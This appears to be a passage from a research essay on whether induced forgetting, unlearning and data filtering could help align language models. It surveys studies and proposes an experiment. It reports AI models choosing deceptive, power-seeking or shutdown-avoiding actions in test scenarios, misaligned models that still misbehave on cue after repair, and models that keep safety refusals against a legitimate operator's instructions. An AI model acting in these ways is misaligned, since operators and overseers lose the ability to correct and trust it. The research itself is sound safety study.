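If the aim is better generalization, a developer can leave the details in place and teach the pattern alongside them. Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, tested this on models that receive new facts in a stream and tend to overwrite old ones. Each example comes with an abstracted version in which placeholders replace the names. "Sarah is John's mother", for instance, becomes a statement that one unnamed person is another's mother. On first meeting an example, the model trains on

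L = α × L(abstracted) + (1 − α) × L(original)

with α usually at 0.5. It then takes four more steps on the original alone, so it still learns who Sarah is.

The test data contained 51 patterns of relationships, each filled in with about 25 different sets of names. For each set of names, the model read all the relationships except one. In just over half the patterns, the missing relationship followed from the others. For example, if Sarah is the mother of both John and Jane, then John and Jane are siblings.

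| Model and training | Relationships it had read | Relationships left out | Forgetting of those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, ordinary | 53.3% | 40.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, with abstractions | 54.5% | 40.9% | 6.4% |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion, ordinary | 71.0% | 55.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion, with abstractions | 72.0% | 65.6% | 0.6% |

The gain on new relationships was large for SmolLM but only about half a percentage point for the two Qwen models. The larger Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, also forgot slightly more of the relationships it had read. Rereading a store of 100 old examples, the usual remedy for forgetting, produced most of the same improvement in SmolLM, bringing it to 63.7 percent on the relationships left out, but lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on them.

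A control experiment on the smaller Qwen model showed that the abstractions had to make sense. When Rahmati and colleagues built them from unrelated sentences with the names removed, the model did worse than with ordinary training. Replacing names with categories such as "city" or "person" helped, but slightly less than removing the names.

In both models in the table, the abstractions improved performance on new relationships without worsening recall of the old ones. But someone has to know what to leave out of the abstracted version. For family relationships, that is obviously the names. In a second dataset, of stories that illustrate proverbs, the shared meaning was harder to isolate, and accuracy on new stories rose only from 60.9 to 61.4 percent.

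## Whether induced forgetting could help alignment

Developers might use induced forgetting for alignment in four ways. They could erase the superficial details of the examples that teach a value, erase dangerous knowledge or bad tendencies, undo a harmful lesson from fine-tuning, or train a model from the start so that it memorizes little. Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others, since a model can, for instance, lose a dangerous fact without its values changing.

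### Erasing the surface of value examples

An assistant trained on answers that are both honest and formal may have learned only to be formal. The Deep Value Benchmark shows that this problem is real, since models predicting a user's choices mostly followed superficial features. The hope is that erasing the formality and the details of particular conversations would leave the honesty.

Making a model forget the superficial parts of what it learned can work only if it has also learned the underlying value and stores it separately. If the model has learned only the rule "be formal", it will stay formal even after it forgets every conversation that taught it the rule. Deleting the rule too would not leave it with the value, because it never learned the value.

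Du and colleagues found that the components their models used to apply general rules to new questions appeared to be a subset of those that reproduced memorized answers. They warn that attempts to reduce memorization could therefore harm reasoning. A precise edit might remove only the components used solely for memorization, but a less precise one would damage both abilities.

Memorized examples can also become useful later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), language models first memorized facts linked by a meaningless symbol. After training on examples with meaningful wording, the models could reinterpret what they had memorized and generalize from it. If values work like facts in this respect, a model that forgets examples of good conduct would lose the chance to learn later what they have in common.

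If a developer knows that a model has tied honesty to a superficial feature such as formal tone, adding informal honest answers to the training data is simpler than inducing forgetting. Forgetting would be more useful if it removed features that nobody had identified, but no method is known to do that selectively.

### Erasing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that when a model is used where mistakes have serious consequences, developers should remove any knowledge and abilities its task doesn't require. Developers can't test for failures they haven't imagined, but a model can't fail in those ways if it lacks the necessary abilities. Casper distinguished a whitelist approach, which keeps only what the task needs, from a blacklist approach, which removes particular facts, skills or tendencies such as dishonesty.

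Casper thought ordinary fine-tuning was too shallow for this because it resembles "learning a thin wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model. He listed several deeper methods, including curated training data, distillation and direct edits to the model. To pass his tests, a model should not regain the unwanted ability when given clever prompts, a little fine-tuning, or relevant documents in its context window.

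The best evidence for his proposal comes from filtering training data. A filtered model never saw the material, so it has nothing to forget, but it shows what a model would be like if forgetting were complete. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing the documents that contained terms related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the pretraining set. On questions about this subject, the models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their other abilities did not appear to decline.

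The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training. But in one of Casper's tests, they answered about as readily as an unfiltered model when the context window included a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore offers little protection if a model can search for the missing information.

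Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, and could cut a medical phrase from an otherwise harmless article. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, matching an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth as much computation. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

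An ignorant model might not recognize what it should refuse. A commenter on Casper's post compared such a model to a rabbit that can't protect itself from predators. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. After training to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as an ordinary model did, and it still answered other questions. They suggest that it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material. It was worse at the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease.

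### Erasing bad tendencies

Fine distinctions matter more for tendencies. To avoid manipulating people, a model must be able to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies, which a model can show without special knowledge.

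In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on text about AI. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about deception, power and avoiding shutdown. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. Only some of the test questions had matching documents.

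| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did help, so O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion needs qualifying. But adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, even though the bad ones stayed in the data. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, while the filtered model had seen hardly any such situations. Each question in their test had only two possible answers, and they trained each model once.

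### Undoing a bad lesson

Forgetting could also repair a model that fine-tuning has made broadly misaligned. If fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, its harmful effects should be as easy to remove as its beneficial ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining lasted much longer.

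The same paper also cites evidence that such repairs can be incomplete. When developers fine-tuned misaligned models to behave well again, the models improved only in situations that resembled a chat. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that models could still misbehave on cue after training on thousands of helpful conversations. A repair therefore has to work in every situation where the model would apply the bad lesson, including untested ones.

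Fine-tuning on examples that go against an unwanted motive can weaken the motive without removing it. In the trading world of Baines and colleagues, a profit-seeking model chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. When 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, that fell to 46 percent.

Developers can often undo unwanted training without making the model forget. If they kept the earlier weights, they can go back to them, and if the training is stored in a separate adapter, they can remove the adapter. Induced forgetting is worth trying when the same training taught the model something they want to keep, but that is also when the wanted and unwanted lessons are hardest to separate.

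### Training models that memorize little

The most ambitious proposal is to prevent memorization from the start. The writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, argues that too much memorization is "the enemy of abstraction". He says ordinary training leads a network to the nearest solution that fits the data, a collection of memorized facts and shortcuts. This solution predicts well on average but fails on unusual cases because the network hasn't learned the underlying rule.

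Karpathy wants a small model with little knowledge, but Gwern wants an enormous one, with more than 10 trillion parameters and perhaps 100 trillion. He would train it on only about 100 million words of text, as varied as possible and with few repetitions. He would also repeatedly raise the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, very high and then lower it again. High rates would "catapult" the network out of solutions that depend on precisely stored details, and low rates would let it refine whatever it found next. Gwern suggests that children's uneven development, with its periods of odd mistakes, may reflect a similar process.

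Such a network would have ample room to memorize. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 100 trillion parameters could hold 360 trillion bits. Uncompressed, 100 million words take only a few billion bits, so the network could hold roughly 100,000 times as much as the text contains. The training method alone would have to prevent memorization. Song and Ye's results on grokking give some reason to doubt that it could, since their larger networks memorized the data before finding the rule, though they did eventually find it.

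Gwern expects the benefit for alignment to come from better generalization. He thinks a model trained this way on a large amount of moral text would learn the values behind the text, as a mature adult does, and so be safe "for the *right* reasons". It would keep behaving well in situations unlike any in its training. He adds that this wouldn't solve alignment in general and rates the whole proposal "unlikely".

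He suggests testing it first on arithmetic, which the language models of 2024 still got wrong in strange ways. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 percent of problems and compare training methods on those alone, because a model can answer easy problems from memory. They would check whether catapulting makes errors on the hard problems fall faster as training grows, even if the model is worse on average at first. They would then look inside the model for a correct method of doing arithmetic. For images, he proposes training a small network to see whether it resists *adversarial examples*, pictures with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. Success in either test would support his account of generalization, but neither test involves values.

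*When Less Memory Helps* (2026) offers limited support for the idea that scarce memory encourages abstraction. A small model read a list of points that together formed the shape of a letter, and later had to give the value at one point. A hint beforehand showed roughly which point that would be. A smaller working memory helped only when the hint revealed little. Presumably the model can store only what it needs when the hint is informative, and otherwise has to work out the whole shape. But these were small models on artificial tasks, and the limit applied to their memory of the current input, not of their training data.

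### Whether safety training would go first

Forgetting may remove a model's good conduct before it removes anything dangerous. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as compressing two sets of data, a very large one from pretraining and a small one from alignment training. If a little new data disturbs the model, then under their assumptions

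worsening on alignment data ≈ k × worsening on pretraining data

where k is proportional to the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull.

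The proof depends on an idealized model of compression and on assumptions about how the data are distributed, so Ji and colleagues also ran experiments. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one was easier in every comparison, though sometimes only by a tiny margin.

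They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a faster initial decline. The initial decline was also faster in models with more pretraining.

If this trend continues, safety training will be more fragile in the largest models. But larger models generally learn more from each example, so they may have learned the unsafe answers faster. The experiments also used training on opposite examples, which differs from weight decay, resets and the curvature edit. An edit that removes the parts of a model that few inputs use would spare safety training if many kinds of input depend on it.

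Other evidence suggests that alignment isn't always the first thing a model loses. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky". Some of a model's safety decisions persisted even when a legitimate operator instructed it to act differently, and fine-tuning sometimes increased this resistance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links a model's return to its pretrained behavior with training examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would say. Developers might protect a model's alignment by leaving such examples out of later training.

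Developers could also teach good conduct earlier, so that elasticity helps preserve it. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same safety training after pretraining. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on documents about good AI made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. Teaching good conduct early doesn't guarantee that it will last, since Baines and colleagues overturned the effect of documents about the charter with a few contrary examples. Developers could also induce forgetting before safety training, provided that the safety training doesn't depend on what the model has lost.

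### Losing rare moral exceptions

Moral rules have exceptions, and many are rare. For example, an honest person may lie to hide someone from an attacker. If Feldman's argument about the long tail applies to values, a model that can't retain single examples will get such cases wrong whenever nothing else in its training indicates the answer. An average score would hide these errors because the model would still do well on ordinary cases.

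Many moral exceptions, however, follow from broader principles. The lie to the attacker follows from the importance of protecting life, which a model can learn from thousands of other examples, just as a network can classify the cow on sand without memorizing the photograph. But a model has to memorize exceptions that rest on convention, such as what a particular profession may keep secret, much as it does irregular plurals.

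Developers also control this data, unlike the long tail of the internet. If they know about a rare exception in advance, they can write many versions of it, explain the reason for it, or put the rule in the context window, as they might do with facts a model lacks. No published study appears to have measured how many moral exceptions models learn from single examples, so the size of the loss is unknown.

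### Keeping a simple but harmful value

Removing detail favours whatever rule is simplest for the model, and that rule may be harmful. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments with bad medical advice, the general lesson, to give harmful answers, was more robust than the narrow lesson, to give them only on medical questions. A method that removes fragile details could therefore remove the restriction to medical questions and keep the general tendency to give harmful answers.

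This is also a problem for Gwern's claim about right reasons. The simplest rule behind a collection of moral writing might be to do what is right, or it might be to say what the writers would approve of. Both rules fit the text, but they lead to different behavior when a model can do wrong without anyone noticing. Better generalization would make the model follow whichever rule it learned more consistently.

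One reply is that developers can change which rule fits best. Kaczér and colleagues prevented most of the broad misalignment by adding a small number of well-chosen helpful answers. Pretraining on good examples may not be enough, because Tice and colleagues found it gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Another reply, from Gwern, is that a network should be easier to inspect once it has reduced its knowledge to a few general rules. A harmful value would then at least be easier to find, though this depends on the same untested training method.

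### A proposed experiment

An experiment could test the central claim directly by training models that differ only in how strongly they memorize. The design below is a proposal, not published work.

Researchers would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on the same 10,000 examples. In 9,700 of them, the right answer is both honest and formal. In 200 it is honest but informal, and in the last 100 it is formal but dishonest because the situation is a rare exception to honesty. The rule "be formal" therefore fits 9,800 examples, and "be honest" fits 9,900. Formality should be the easier rule to learn, since otherwise even ordinary training would favour honesty. Half of the rare exceptions should follow from a principle that other training data illustrate, such as protecting life, and half from conventions that appear nowhere else in the data, such as the bluffs allowed in an invented game.

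Researchers could increase memorization with Zhang and Emami's training objective, and reduce it below the ordinary level with the *TRAP* penalty on details that a reference model can't predict. They would measure how many bits each copy had memorized and check that the copies were equally good at unrelated tasks.

The main test would use new situations where the honest answer is informal and the formal one is dishonest. It should score the models' behavior, not the principles they state. A separate score would cover new cases of the rare exceptions and cases that resemble them but call for honesty.

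| Result when models memorize less | What it would support |
|---|---|
| More honest in new situations, exceptions kept | Forgetting helps models learn values |
| More honest, but exceptions lost | Forgetting helps with common cases and harms rare ones |
| No change in honesty | Memorization is not what keeps models from learning the value |
| Less honest | Stored examples help models learn the value |

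Bayat and colleagues' work on spurious cues predicts that a model that can't memorize the 200 informal examples will learn honesty instead of the formality rule. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment without those examples. If models that memorized less were still more honest, forgetting itself would make models more likely to learn values than surface features. If they were no longer more honest, forgetting would help only by making models learn from exceptions that developers had supplied.

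A final stage would fine-tune all the copies on the same neutral text and test them again. If the copies that had memorized the least lost their honesty first, the worry about safety training would apply to this method too.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Baines and colleagues came closest but did not vary memorization. The experiment would need only fine-tuning, so a research group could run it on open models. It would not settle whether Gwern's proposal works, since that involves training from scratch at a far larger scale, but a clear negative result would weaken his case that memorization keeps models from learning values.
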